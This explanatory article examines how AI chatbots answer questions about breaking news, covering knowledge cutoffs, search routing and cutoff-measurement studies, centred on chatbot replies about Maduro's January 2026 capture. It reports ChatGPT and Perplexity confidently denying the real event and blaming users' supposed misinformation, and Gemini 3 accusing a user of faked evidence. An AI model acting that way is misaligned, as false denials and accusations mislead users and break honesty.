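# How AI assistants should say what they do not know about unfolding events

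## How a chatbot answers a question about today's news

An AI chatbot, or AI assistant, is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Perplexity are among the best known. Each runs on a large language model, a system that learned to produce text by training on an enormous collection of text that stops at some date. People still ask chatbots about the day's events. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 surveys in which about one in ten US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes. Worldwide, 7% of news consumers did so every week, as did 15% of those under 25.

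The best chatbots now answer most questions about today's news correctly. When one fails, it may deny that the event happened, decline to answer or say nothing useful, and the user has little information to explain why. Some users conclude that somebody is hiding the news from them.

In the early hours of Saturday 3 January 2026, US forces struck Venezuela, captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him out of the country. President Donald Trump announced the operation on social media hours later (Fortune, 2026). That same day, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) recounts two of the replies. ChatGPT began with "That didn't happen" and denied that the United States had invaded Venezuela or captured Maduro. Perplexity called the premise of the question "not supported by credible reporting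 or official records" and described Maduro as still president "as of late 2025". *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom Wired quoted, adds that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

### Training data and the knowledge cutoff

Developers make a language model in two broad steps. In pretraining, the model processes the collected text and adjusts billions of internal numbers until it predicts well which words come next. Those numbers store whatever the model retains about the world. In post-training, the developer turns this text predictor into an assistant with a certain manner and certain limits.

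Anthropic says it trained its model Claude Sonnet 5.5 on a mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, which is text that other models generated. The company filtered the data and removed duplicates, put the model through substantial post-training, and assessed it before deciding which misuse protections to release it with. This kind of work takes months, and new events happen during that time.

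A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which it has no training data, or too little to answer reliably. Anthropic's specification page *Claude Fable 5.1* gives separate dates for these two conditions, a "training data cutoff" and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which the model's knowledge is most complete and dependable. The two dates can differ because people keep writing about an event for years, so if a model's training data end soon after an event, they include only the first few accounts of it. The date a developer publishes is the stated cutoff. Tests sometimes show that a model's knowledge actually ends at a different date, its effective cutoff.

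A model is already out of date when it is released because its training data end earlier. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the model's training data run to January 2026, and the company released it on 9 June. Its successor, Fable 5.1, has data to June 2026 and came out on 1 September, a short gap for the industry. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026), a practitioner's tally from June, lists gaps of nearly five months for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and about sixteen months for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash.

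The gap then widens for as long as people use the model. Anthropic does not plan to retire Fable 5 before June 2027, when its newest training data will be almost a year and a half old. Even the latest models can be months out of date. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* listed June 2026 as the cutoff for all four current Claude models, so their training data included nothing about that autumn's events.

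### What search and the system prompt add

Developers give models access to current news mainly through retrieval, which means fetching outside documents, usually by web search, for the model to use in its answer. The software sends a query to a search engine and adds text from the results to the model's input, and the model then writes its reply. This does not change the model's memory, so if somebody asks the same question an hour later in a new conversation, the software has to search again.

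A chatbot's accuracy on fresh news depends mostly on the search step. Over two weeks in February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues asked six commercial chatbots 2,100 questions drawn from same-day BBC reporting in six languages. Every question had five possible answers, so blind guessing would score 20%. In a comparison with search switched off, the models scored between 51% and 61%, well above chance, presumably because background knowledge often makes one option look likelier than the rest. With search on, scores ranged from 89% to 97%. They fell by 16 to 17 points on average when the questions came without answer options. More than 70% of the errors occurred because the search found the wrong source or nothing relevant. When a model had the right article, it almost always extracted the right answer.

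The system prompt is a set of instructions from the developer that the model receives before the user's first message. A language model has no clock, so the prompt can supply the date, along with other information that training could not. The November version of Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) contains a slot that the software fills with the current date and time. It also gives the model's cutoff, the end of May 2026, and tells Claude not to confirm or deny claims about later events that it cannot verify without a search.

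The same prompt also contains a little news. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its models to comply with US export controls, and it restored access on 1 July. Claude Opus 5 has no training data on these events, so the prompt describes them, instructs Claude not to deny them and recommends a search for anything newer. A developer can do this for a handful of events that users are sure to ask about, but cannot keep a model up to date on the news this way.

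### One question, stage by stage

A question about the raid on Caracas passes through six stages, and the chatbots in Wired's test parted ways in the middle of them.

A chatbot first draws on what its model learned in training. The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, according to CJR. Its training data would have contained a great deal about Maduro as president of Venezuela and about American hostility to his government, but nothing about his capture. In 2024, the correct answer to a question about the US invasion of Venezuela was that there had been no such invasion. A model that answers from memory alone will tend to repeat that answer fluently, with no sign that it is out of date.

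Unless the prompt gives the current date, a model tends to write as if today were the day its training data end. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran into this in November 2025, when he tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. Storyboard18 reports that the model, whose pretraining data ran only through 2024, kept insisting that it was still 2024. It had no internet connection at first, and it accused Karpathy of trickery, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. It apologised once it could reach live information.

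Giving a model the date does not always solve the problem. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes passages of Gemini 3's reasoning from February 2026, when the model had both the date and fresh search results. The passages treat real news stories as "alternate reality or satire" and raise the possibility that the whole exchange is a test. The model's replies were still nearly always reasonable, so a user who read only those would have seen little sign of the problem.

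Perplexity's reply to Wired has a milder form of the same problem. The phrase "as of late 2025" fairly described the system's information, but the reply also ruled out a raid on 3 January 2026, which information from late 2025 cannot do.

The third stage is the decision to search, and ChatGPT almost certainly failed here. Live search costs money and slows the reply, so chatbots do not search for every question. An automatic process called search routing determines whether the chatbot answers from memory or searches first. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says only that ChatGPT "may" search when a question would benefit from current information, though users can also start a search themselves. Companies do not disclose how their routing works. CJR points out that ChatGPT answered the same question correctly two days later, after a web search, and OpenAI is unlikely to have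 retrained the model in between.

Perplexity seems to have failed at this stage too. A company spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". In CJR's reading, the flag caused the system to use less computing power on the question, so the answer may have relied on outdated data.

If Claude and Google's chatbot confirmed the capture, they must have got through this stage, because neither could have known about it from memory. The Claude 4.5 models in service that winter had training data up to July or August 2025, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, and Gemini 3's stopped in 2024. Claude's training data was more recent than that of Wired's ChatGPT by most of a year, but the extra months did not help with this question.

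Marcus notes that reputable news organisations had reported the story before Wired asked its questions, so this was a retrieval gap, a failure to obtain information that already existed. In the first minutes after the explosions, a search might instead have run into a data void, a topic on which little or no reliable material has yet been published.

A chatbot can also find the reports and discount them. For Republic World's *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro’s Capture* (2026), a journalist put a similar question to four chatbots on 5 January. Gemini, Perplexity and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, confirmed the capture and cited sources. ChatGPT drew on news articles and social media posts about the capture but presented them as speculative. Asked later whether the operation was legal, it called the event fictitious and said that Trump was not the sitting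 president. The journalist gives the model's cutoff as 31 August 2025, seven months after Trump returned to office, so an old cutoff can hardly be the whole explanation. This was only one journalist's session, and Suzgun and colleagues found that models usually read a correct source correctly, which suggests that failures this late in the process are fairly rare.

The fifth stage is the wording, where an ordinary gap in knowledge became a false statement. With the same information, ChatGPT could have replied that its data ended in 2024 and that it had not searched. Instead, it told the user that the event had not happened, which is premise denial. It then offered reasons for the user's supposed confusion, including "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation". Perplexity's reply was similar, suggesting that any such claims probably came from misinformation.

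Wired called these replies "expected behavior" for systems with a knowledge cutoff. CJR disagrees and argues that a company that advertises live search has shipped a defective product if its chatbot doesn't search when asked a plain question about current events. Marcus blames the design of language models, which cannot update themselves as the world changes. Each of these explains why the chatbot lacked the information, but it did not have to deny the event.

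Finally, the reader has to interpret the answer. Someone who had just watched the president announce Maduro's capture would have known that ChatGPT was wrong, but not why. CJR worries that people who were less sure might have concluded that the news reports had fooled them. Others distrust the chatbot instead. In That Howling Infinite's *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026) recounts a blogger's long dispute with ChatGPT over the capture. Such distrust can easily lead to the suppression reading, the conclusion that a missing or wrong answer results from deliberate concealment.

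### Four situations that look alike

When a chatbot does not confirm an event that a user asks about, the user may be in any of four situations, each of which calls for a different next step.

| Situation | What lies behind the reply | Example | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant does not know | Its memory stops before the event, and no search ran | ChatGPT in Wired's test | Ask it to search |
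| The assistant did not find it | A search ran and missed the reports, or reliable reports do not exist yet | A search minutes after the first explosions in Caracas | Look elsewhere, or ask again later |
| The event did not happen | Evidence contradicts the claim | Fake photographs of Maduro's arrest | Drop the claim |
| The assistant has instructions not to say | The developer has set a refusal or a stock reply for the topic | Meta's assistant in July 2024 | Use another source |

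A confident denial should rest on evidence that the claim is false. As news of Maduro's capture spread, so did pictures of him at an airfield under armed escort. Fact-checkers at the European Broadcasting Union examined the pictures for *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*, and a watermark detector confirmed that some came from Google's AI tools. An assistant that tells a user "those pictures are fake" has that evidence. ChatGPT denied the capture with the confidence such evidence would justify, when it only lacked information about the event. The capture was real and the photographs were fake, so a habit of denying surprising claims would have failed users that day as badly as a habit of accepting them.

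Policy silence, the fourth situation, occurred when Meta set its assistant to avoid questions about the July 2024 attempt on Trump's life. Nothing in the accounts of Wired's test points to a similar rule about Venezuela, but a user could not have told from the replies whether one existed. Even a careful instruction to "neither confirm nor deny" a claim can cause this confusion. Officials use that phrase when they are guarding a secret, so an assistant that echoed it could seem to be concealing something when it merely had no data.

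An outsider cannot always tell which situation applies. Perplexity's reply could belong in either of the first two rows, since Dwyer's explanation leaves open whether the system ran a weak search or none. The company's own software can record whether a search ran, what it returned and whether a rule about the topic applied. The system therefore has most of the information the user needs to tell the four situations apart when the reply goes out. The question is how the reply can show the user which one applies.

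## What a model knows about where its own knowledge ends

A reply can state the model's own limit, for example that its knowledge ends in June 2026 and the event came later. This requires the correct cutoff and today's date, and training does not reliably provide either. Any cutoff is also approximate, because a model's knowledge does not stop at a single date.

### Why knowledge thins out before it stops

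Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, measured how memory runs out in models that people use now. They assembled 200 four-option questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, on economic data, policy, industries and share prices in China and the United States, and had each model answer without searching. To the monthly scores they fitted a curve with a high plateau, a straight decline and a low plateau. If S is the last month on the high plateau and B the first month on the low one, the fitted accuracy in a month t between them is

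a(t) = a_low + (a_high − a_low) × (B − t) / (B − S)

Li and colleagues estimate a model's effective cutoff as B, the date at which its recall stops falling. For Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, recall starts to fall at S, in October 2025, and B is June 2026. Anthropic also gives June 2026, both as the end of the training data and as the date up to which the model's knowledge is reliable, and Li and colleagues count this as close agreement. But on these questions, the model's recall had been falling for eight months by then.

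An increase in the questions' difficulty can't explain such declines. As a control, four older models with no training data from these months answered the same questions. Their average score fell by only 3 to 5 points over about a year, while the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fell by 50.

Part of the explanation is that people have had little time to write about the newest events. In *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines*, the engineer Shankar (2026) ran a similar quiz on events listed in Wikipedia and also got smooth curves. Shankar adds that the curves are smooth partly because a model can guess some events that happened just after its data ends from what came before.

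Developers also train models in stages, on data of different ages, so no single cutoff date describes such a model well. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, gives some examples. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra has pre-training data up to September 2025 and post-training data up to May 2026. For Grok 4.6, xAI used data from as late as June 2026 in what it calls "supplemental training". Post-training mostly teaches skills and manner, so eight months of newer data at that stage may not add eight months of knowledge about events.

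Then there is the age of the text itself. Developers take much of their training text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and a crawl made in 2023 picks up plenty of pages that nobody has touched since 2019. *Dated Data*, a 2024 paper by Jeffrey Cheng and colleagues, is the classic study of the effect. They took documents that exist in many dated versions, such as Wikipedia articles, and computed a model's perplexity on each version. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), perplexity is

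exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p_i )

where p_i is the probability the model gave to token i before seeing it. Low perplexity means that the text closely fits what the model learned. The date of the version with the lowest perplexity is the effective cutoff for that source, and it often came well before the stated one. As Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, recount, the 2024 paper traced the mismatch to outdated pages in Common Crawl and to failures of deduplication, the step that should remove repeated copies of a text.

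Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, compared perplexity dates with the known end of the training data for 13 open models and found an average difference of 2.7 years. For OLMo-7B, whose data run to early 2023, the best-fitting Wikipedia text dates from early 2020. They treat this gap as an error because they wanted to predict when the data ended, but it is a useful result for the question Cheng and colleagues asked, which was which version of the text a model had retained.

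A model may answer from older text even when it has learned newer facts. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested current models on Vietnam's 2025 redrawing of its administrative map. Most of the models that knew about the reform still used the old map to answer plain questions, but used the new one when the question named the reform. A tester who asks only plain questions will therefore wrongly conclude that the model's knowledge is out of date, while one who names the event will overestimate the accuracy of the answers ordinary users get.

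### Stated dates against measured ones

Computing perplexity requires access to a model's internal probabilities, which limits Cheng and colleagues' method to open models. Pęzik and colleagues, at the University of Lodz, instead used models' answers to questions about the news. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from them, and selected by hand the 1,713 that nobody could have answered before the event, about seven a week. One question was who was shot dead outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. The model that drafted the questions also scored each answer from 0 to 2 against the correct one, and its scores agreed well with those of two human raters. An algorithm called PELT then split the scores, in date order, into stretches with different averages, adding a break only where it improved the fit by more than a set penalty.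 A break where the average drops is a candidate for the model's knowledge cutoff.

The scores of Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025, dropped at two points. They averaged 1.25 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. The share of questions it declined rose from 29% to 47% and then 95% across the same periods. Anthropic's stated cutoff was January 2025, which fits the later drop. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the earlier one may mark the end of an initial round of pretraining, after which Anthropic added more recent material selectively.

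I'm less sure of that reading than the neat dates invite one to be, and their own results give a reason for doubt.

Eleven models from nine developers have a break dated 19 or 26 February 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have stopped collecting data in the same week. More likely, the questions get harder at that point, or there is less of the web text that all the companies draw on.

For current models, Li and colleagues' cutoff dates are the best available. They measured March 2026 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which matches Google's stated date, though Google warns that the model's knowledge stops in January 2025 in some domains. OpenAI's stated dates are too early by this measure. It gives 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra and 16 February 2026 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but both models reached their low plateau only in June. The June estimate for Sol is unreliable, because when the researchers redrew the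 sample of questions 1,000 times, only 38.5% of the runs gave a date within a month of June. The estimate for Astra hardly changed. OpenAI also discloses that it collected some of Astra's training data as late as August, which may help explain the gap between that model's stated and measured dates.

When a model's knowledge ends also depends on the subject. Haiku 5.5's knowledge of market-wide price movements ended in March 2026, and its knowledge of industries ended in June. The estimate for economic data and policy is August, two months after the stated end of the training data, but August is at the edge of the period tested, so the estimate may be an artefact.

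Other tests put the effective cutoff before the stated one. Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, asked 15 models from seven companies to recall how markets had turned out in particular months, and set each model's cutoff at the last month for which it offered an outcome in more than a tenth of its attempts. These cutoffs were up to eight months earlier than the stated ones. Shankar found a similar gap in Claude Opus 5. Anthropic gives its cutoff as May 2026, but it did no better on Shankar's quiz than models with a January cutoff, and a check on software package versions gave the same result. Shankar presents this as one engineer's estimate.

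Jozefiak (2026), in *How Stale Is Your AI?*, reviewed 20 current models in September and found that developers had published a cutoff date for only ten.

### Asking the model for the date

Pęzik and colleagues also asked each model for its own cutoff. The models below are all from 2024 or 2025.

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured break or breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
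| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Mid-2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

A model learns about itself largely as it learns about anything else, from text, and most of that text is older than the model. Both GPT-OSS models, OpenChat 3.5 and, in one of its two answers, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave September 2021 as their cutoff. That was the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, so they were probably repeating what the web said about ChatGPT. Llama 3.3 correctly repeated its developer's date, but its performance had already dropped on material from months before that date.

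### Which facts a model claims to know

An assistant does not strictly need the date if it can tell whether it knows a given fact. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, built a benchmark called FinDendro to test whether models can do this. They were interested in finance, where an analyst who tests a model's forecasts on past data must be sure the model doesn't already know the outcomes.

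FinDendro contains 2,226 dated facts about the United States between 1999 and 2026: 1,353 monthly economic figures, 540 month-end share prices and 333 Federal Reserve interest-rate outcomes. Each fact is used in four prompts. The simplest asks only for the value, such as US inflation in June 2023, with the options 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.2% and 2.8%. The "recall" prompt lists each value twice, once saying that the model knows it and once saying that it is guessing, so the model gives its answer and says whether it knows it by choosing one of eight options. The "predict" prompt words the same choice as a forecast. The last prompt adds an instruction to answer as if it were the end of the month before.

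A model can do well on such questions without remembering anything, because the previous month's figure is often still correct and the Federal Reserve left interest rates unchanged in 78% of months. Qian and colleagues therefore measured knowledge on 1,340 controlled facts. These are the figures for which repeating last month's value gives the wrong answer, plus all the rate decisions, scored so that rises, cuts and holds count equally. A model that guesses would then score about 27%.

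Two rules turn the results into dates. Let A be a model's accuracy averaged over two quarters, and A₀ its average accuracy for 2015 to 2020. The "actual cutoff", an effective cutoff for this kind of fact, is the last quarter in which A stays above the midpoint between A₀ and chance:

A > (A₀ + 0.27) / 2

The "model-identified cutoff" is the last quarter in which the share of facts the model labels as known stays above half its 2015 to 2020 level.

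GPT-5 answered 76% of the controlled facts correctly but claimed to know only 38% of the full set. It was right 95% of the time when it claimed to know a fact, and still right 61% of the time when it said it did not. But it correctly identified where its knowledge ends. Its accuracy and its claims to know both fell off in the third quarter of 2024, which matches OpenAI's stated cutoff of September 2024, and it said it did not know any of the 231 controlled facts after that point. This result matters more for someone asking about recent news, because the typical failure there is a confident answer about something the model cannot know.

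Some of GPT-5's underclaiming may also be justified. The gap between how often it was right and how often it claimed to know was widest for share prices, where it picked the right value 59% of the time and claimed to know it 5% of the time. Someone who remembers that Intel traded in the mid-fifties in January 2021 can pick $55.51 from four options and still truthfully say they don't know the closing price. For Federal Reserve decisions, which are easier to remember exactly, the gap was much smaller for all four large models.

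Meta's Llama 3.3 70B erred in the more harmful direction. Its accuracy fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, but it continued to claim knowledge until early 2023, seven quarters longer. Even after its measured boundary, it claimed to know 22% of the facts. Its stated cutoff is December 2023, and it does have some knowledge from after mid-2021. On Pęzik and colleagues' news questions, it did well until February 2023 and tolerably until September, and Jia found that recall in the closely related Llama 3.1 70B ended exactly at Meta's stated date. Exact monthly figures presumably need more repetition in the training data than major news stories do, so recall of them ends earlier.

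The four large models in FinDendro date from 2024 and 2025, so its results may not hold for newer models. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models and found that 44% had largely disappeared in newer ones. Underclaiming, however, persists. Li and colleagues put their questions for January to September 2026 to five recent models twice, once with a forced choice and once with "I don't know" as an extra option. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.8% when it had to choose. With the extra option, it declined to answer 96.4% of the questions and got 98.4% of the rest right. A rough correction for lucky guesses suggests that it knew roughly 38% of the answers, ten times as many as it gave. GPT-5.6 Sol declined 87.4% and was right on about three quarters of the rest.

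So a current model's "I don't know" about a recent month is cautious and often understates the model's knowledge. It is a poor guide to what the training data contain, but it seldom misleads users the way a false denial does. However, these results come from multiple-choice tests that offered "I don't know" as an answer, and a chatbot user's question rarely does.

A model can also correctly remember a fact that is no longer true. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models, with cutoffs between 2022 and 2024, on questions about who holds a post or owns a company. Llama 2, for instance, named Thomas Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026. Methods that look for signs of uncertainty in a model could hardly tell outdated answers from current ones, scoring 0.49 to 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector trained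 specifically on outdated facts, using the models' internal activity, scored 0.83 to 0.95. That activity can't reflect the changes themselves, which happened after the models were trained, so the detector presumably picks up traits that make a fact likely to have expired. All six models are old and small by current standards. Still, the result suggests that a model can be sure of a fact that has since changed, which helps explain how ChatGPT could be so definite about Maduro.

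### What year the model takes it to be

An assistant also needs the current date to place an event before or after its cutoff. Developers usually supply it in the system prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues at Stanford studied how far the date's influence extends, and tested the current year in two ways.

One test uses the tense of verbs. The researchers gave a model the words "In 1960 there" and looked at the probabilities of the next word. "Was" implies that 1960 has passed, while "will" would imply that it is still to come. They repeated this for a range of years. With p_y(past) as the combined probability of "was" and "were" after year y, and p_y(future) as that of "is", "are" and "will", the implied current year is

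the first year y for which p_y(past) < p_y(future)

For the 13 open models before post-training, this year was on average within about ten months of the end of the pretraining data. The method estimates that date far better than perplexity does.

In the other test, the researchers ask a model for the year in ten different wordings and average the answers. Before post-training, the answers are vague. One small model, OLMo2-1B, averaged 2011, with a spread of 15 years. After post-training, it answered 2023 every time. When the researchers repeated the post-training with every year in the data shifted by a fixed number of years, the model's answer moved by almost exactly that number. A model's answer to "what year is it?" therefore comes largely from the examples used to turn it into an assistant.

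The researchers then tried to change the year with a system prompt, using 351 target years from 1900 to 2250. In a version of OLMo2-1B that they had trained to use such prompts, the year the model stated matched the target in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by its verbs matched in only 1.7%. Retraining on shifted years moved the implied year only for targets near the original year. Direct edits to the model's internal numbers could change either the stated or the implied year, but not both.

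Those two percentages come from one very small model, and larger ones vary. Qwen3.5-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B both stated the target year every time, but the year implied by their verbs matched it in 53.3% and 1.1% of cases, respectively. Most of the targets were also decades or centuries away from the training data, while a real assistant has to adjust its sense of the date by only a year or two. OLMo2-1B's verbs did match when the target was 2029, six years past the end of its data, but when the target was 2041 they implied 2024.

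The split might explain why Gemini 3, in February 2026, still treated real news as possible satire in its reasoning when it had the date and fresh search results. An assistant might state the date correctly because it is in the prompt, while the associations it learned in pretraining still place that year in the future, so a news report from that year looks like fiction or a test. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured verbs and stated years in open models, but did not test whether a model with a lagging implied year is more likely to reject a news report. Gemini's behaviour could also come from post-training, if that included many invented scenarios.

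*ViAdminShift* offers some evidence that a date in the system prompt can change some models' answers about the world, as well as the year they state. On one set of questions, 12 of 16 models gave only the pre-reform map of Vietnam in at least 89% of answers when the prompt contained no date. The other four, among them Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, did so in 6% to 70% of answers, and adding a post-reform date cut that to between 0% and 38%. In *FinDendro*, an instruction changed what GPT-5 said about its knowledge but left the knowledge in place. Telling the model to answer as of a past date cut its claims of prior knowledge from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%.

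### Gemini 3 and the missing year

The best-known case of a model getting the year wrong is Karpathy's conversation with Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025. Google put the model into its search engine on the day of its release (Goldman, 2025, *Google releases its heavily hyped Gemini 3 AI in a sweeping rollout*). When Karpathy told the model the date and offered evidence, the model accused him of using fake images and doctored search results (VOI, *Gemini 3 Surprised Now 2025, This Is The Cause*). Karpathy then found that he had not switched on the Google Search tool. Once he did, the model accepted the date and wrote, "I am suffering from a massive case of temporal shock right now" (BusinessGhana, *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*).

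Gemini 3 assumed that the present was the point where its training data ended. This is almost never right, because a model is already out of date when it is released. A model talking with a user should assume that its data ended some time ago. If Gemini 3 had done so, Karpathy's date would have seemed ordinary, and it could have explained his evidence without a conspiracy.

Other models make the same mistake as Gemini 3. When Shankar asked recent models for today's date, their answers roughly tracked the point where their factual knowledge ended. The test excluded OpenAI's newest models because the company's software adds the real date to every request.

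### What an assistant can truthfully say about its cutoff

A model cannot directly observe its own training cutoff. If the developer has supplied a date, as Anthropic does in Claude's system prompt, the model can report it accurately by saying who supplied it, as in "Anthropic gives June 2026 as my cutoff." Otherwise, any date it offers is a guess, which can be off by years, as happened with GPT-OSS.

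An assistant can say that its information is patchy for the months before its cutoff date and mostly absent after it. Saying "I know about events up to June 2026" would overstate its knowledge, because coverage thins out months earlier and differs by subject. Saying "I know nothing after April 2026" can also be false, as it would have been for GPT-6 Astra.

If a model has no memory of an event that a user mentions, how much it should doubt that the event happened depends on the supposed date. Suppose the model recalls a share r of the real events of a given month and never recalls events that did not occur. When it has no memory of an event, the odds that the event took place should be multiplied by 1 − r. For a major event several years before the cutoff, r might be 0.9, so the odds fall to a tenth of what they were. In the last months before the cutoff, r might be 0.1, so the odds barely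 change. After the cutoff, r is zero, so a lack of memory is no evidence about whether the event happened.

The model therefore cannot truthfully deny a recent event from memory alone, however confident it is. It can say that the event falls near or after the end of its training data and that it would have to search to find out whether it happened.

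## Deciding to search, and what a search can miss

An assistant that cannot settle a question from memory can search for the answer. In some products, a separate program sorts incoming questions to determine whether to search, while in others the model decides, following the developer's instructions. Either way, the system decides before it has seen any news about the event.

### What sets off a search

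Companies keep their routing rules private, but *FutureMind* (2026), a paper about a research system for small language models, publishes similar ones. Under those rules, the model should search when its knowledge is insufficient, when the question involves the latest data or anything after its training cutoff, and when it meets an unfamiliar term. The rules depend on the model's estimate of what it knows. A question about Maduro's capture contains no unfamiliar terms, and a model that assumes it is still 2024 has no reason to think the event happened after its cutoff, so it may not search.

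The trade-off behind any such rule is simple. A search is worth running when

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the answer from memory is wrong, L is the harm a wrong answer would do, and c is the cost of the search in money and delay. The weak point is p. ChatGPT's training data covered Venezuela at length and contained no invasion, so an estimate of p based on that memory would have been tiny. Surprising events are the ones for which memory is most misleading, and they are also the ones for which a model is least likely to suspect it.

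The wording of a question can affect whether an assistant searches. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) gave commercial models 200 questions drawn from news articles of 17 and 18 November 2025 and 200 general-knowledge questions. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and xAI's Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the others. Wording may explain part of that difference, because more than half of the news questions contained a year or a word such as "recent" or "latest". GPT-5 mini searched on 98% of the news questions with such wording and 82% of those without it, while Grok 4 Fast searched on 99% and 77%. The size of the effect is uncertain because these are small models from 2025 and the researchers split the questions this way after seeing the results.

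A third model in the study, Mistral Small, searched on only 39 of 191 news questions and got 38 of those right. On the other 152, it chose "not enough information" 90 times. In those 90 cases, it seems to have detected that it lacked the answer but did not run the search that could have supplied it. For a user, that is still better than a false denial.

Developers' instructions also affect how often a model searches, but less than the choice of model does. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations to models from four companies. GPT-5.3 searched on 140 of them, DeepSeek's model on 584, Grok 4.3 on 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. They then swapped search instructions between OpenAI models. Under GPT-5.3's instructions, the older o4-mini cut its searches from 634 to 478, still more than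 three times as many as GPT-5.3 ran. Rewriting the search instructions in a system prompt therefore can't remove most of the difference between models.

Searching every time would avoid the problem, but it takes time and money and can also make answers worse. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that correctly decline an unanswerable question when they have no search tool, but try to answer it when irrelevant search results confuse them. Some of its test questions rest on a false premise, and a question about why the United States invaded Venezuela looks the same to a model with old training data. Amani and colleagues also found that search didn't always help. On the prompts where GPT-5.3 chose to search, a language model judge rated the factual accuracy of its answers at 3.50 out of 5, against 2.81 with search switched off. For Claude, which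 searched far more often, the scores were 3.29 with search and 3.41 without.

### The Tow Center's retest

Wired put its question to the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini a little before 9 am Eastern time on 3 January. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes it as "Why did the U.S. invade Venezuela and capture its leader Nicolás Maduro?" The question contains no date and no word like "today".

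On 5 January, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism put the same question to ChatGPT, which searched the web and answered correctly. In their CJR article, they reason that ChatGPT would have given outdated answers consistently if the knowledge cutoff had been the real limit. They conclude that the problem was ChatGPT's inconsistent decisions about when to search.

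Other reports fit that conclusion. Slashdot commenters wrote that ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot were already giving current answers on the afternoon of the raid, yet Republic World's journalist got a denial from ChatGPT on the same day as the Tow Center's successful retest. But a single retest can't show what had changed in the meantime. By 5 January the capture was the biggest story in the world, and a router that takes account of news traffic would have handled the question differently. OpenAI could also have adjusted the system after Wired's article.

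According to Wired's story, *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*, Perplexity flagged the question as "likely fraud" and sent it to a "lower-tier model". The company says it has taken steps to prevent a repeat. CJR attributes the flag to something in the question's phrasing or context. If it was the phrasing, the filter could also flag other true questions about astonishing events, because they read much like hoaxes.

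Wired called all this "expected behavior", while the Tow Center called it a product defect. Which description fits depends partly on whether one means the model or the product. Wired's phrase is accurate for a language model working alone, but people use products, and the Tow Center quotes what the companies promise about theirs. Perplexity advertises content "sourced from the Web in real time", and OpenAI promises that ChatGPT "will choose to search" depending on the question. Wired also advises users to remember that chatbots may be stuck in the past. The Tow Center objects that this leaves users to predict whether the chatbot will search, a decision they can't see.

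The Tow Center has the stronger argument, especially against Perplexity, which made the firmer promise. Developers can't entirely prevent a probabilistic router from skipping searches it should have run, but they can control what the reply claims when no search has run. As one Slashdot commenter pointed out, nobody would have complained if the chatbots had said they didn't know about recent events.

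### How a search misses reports that exist

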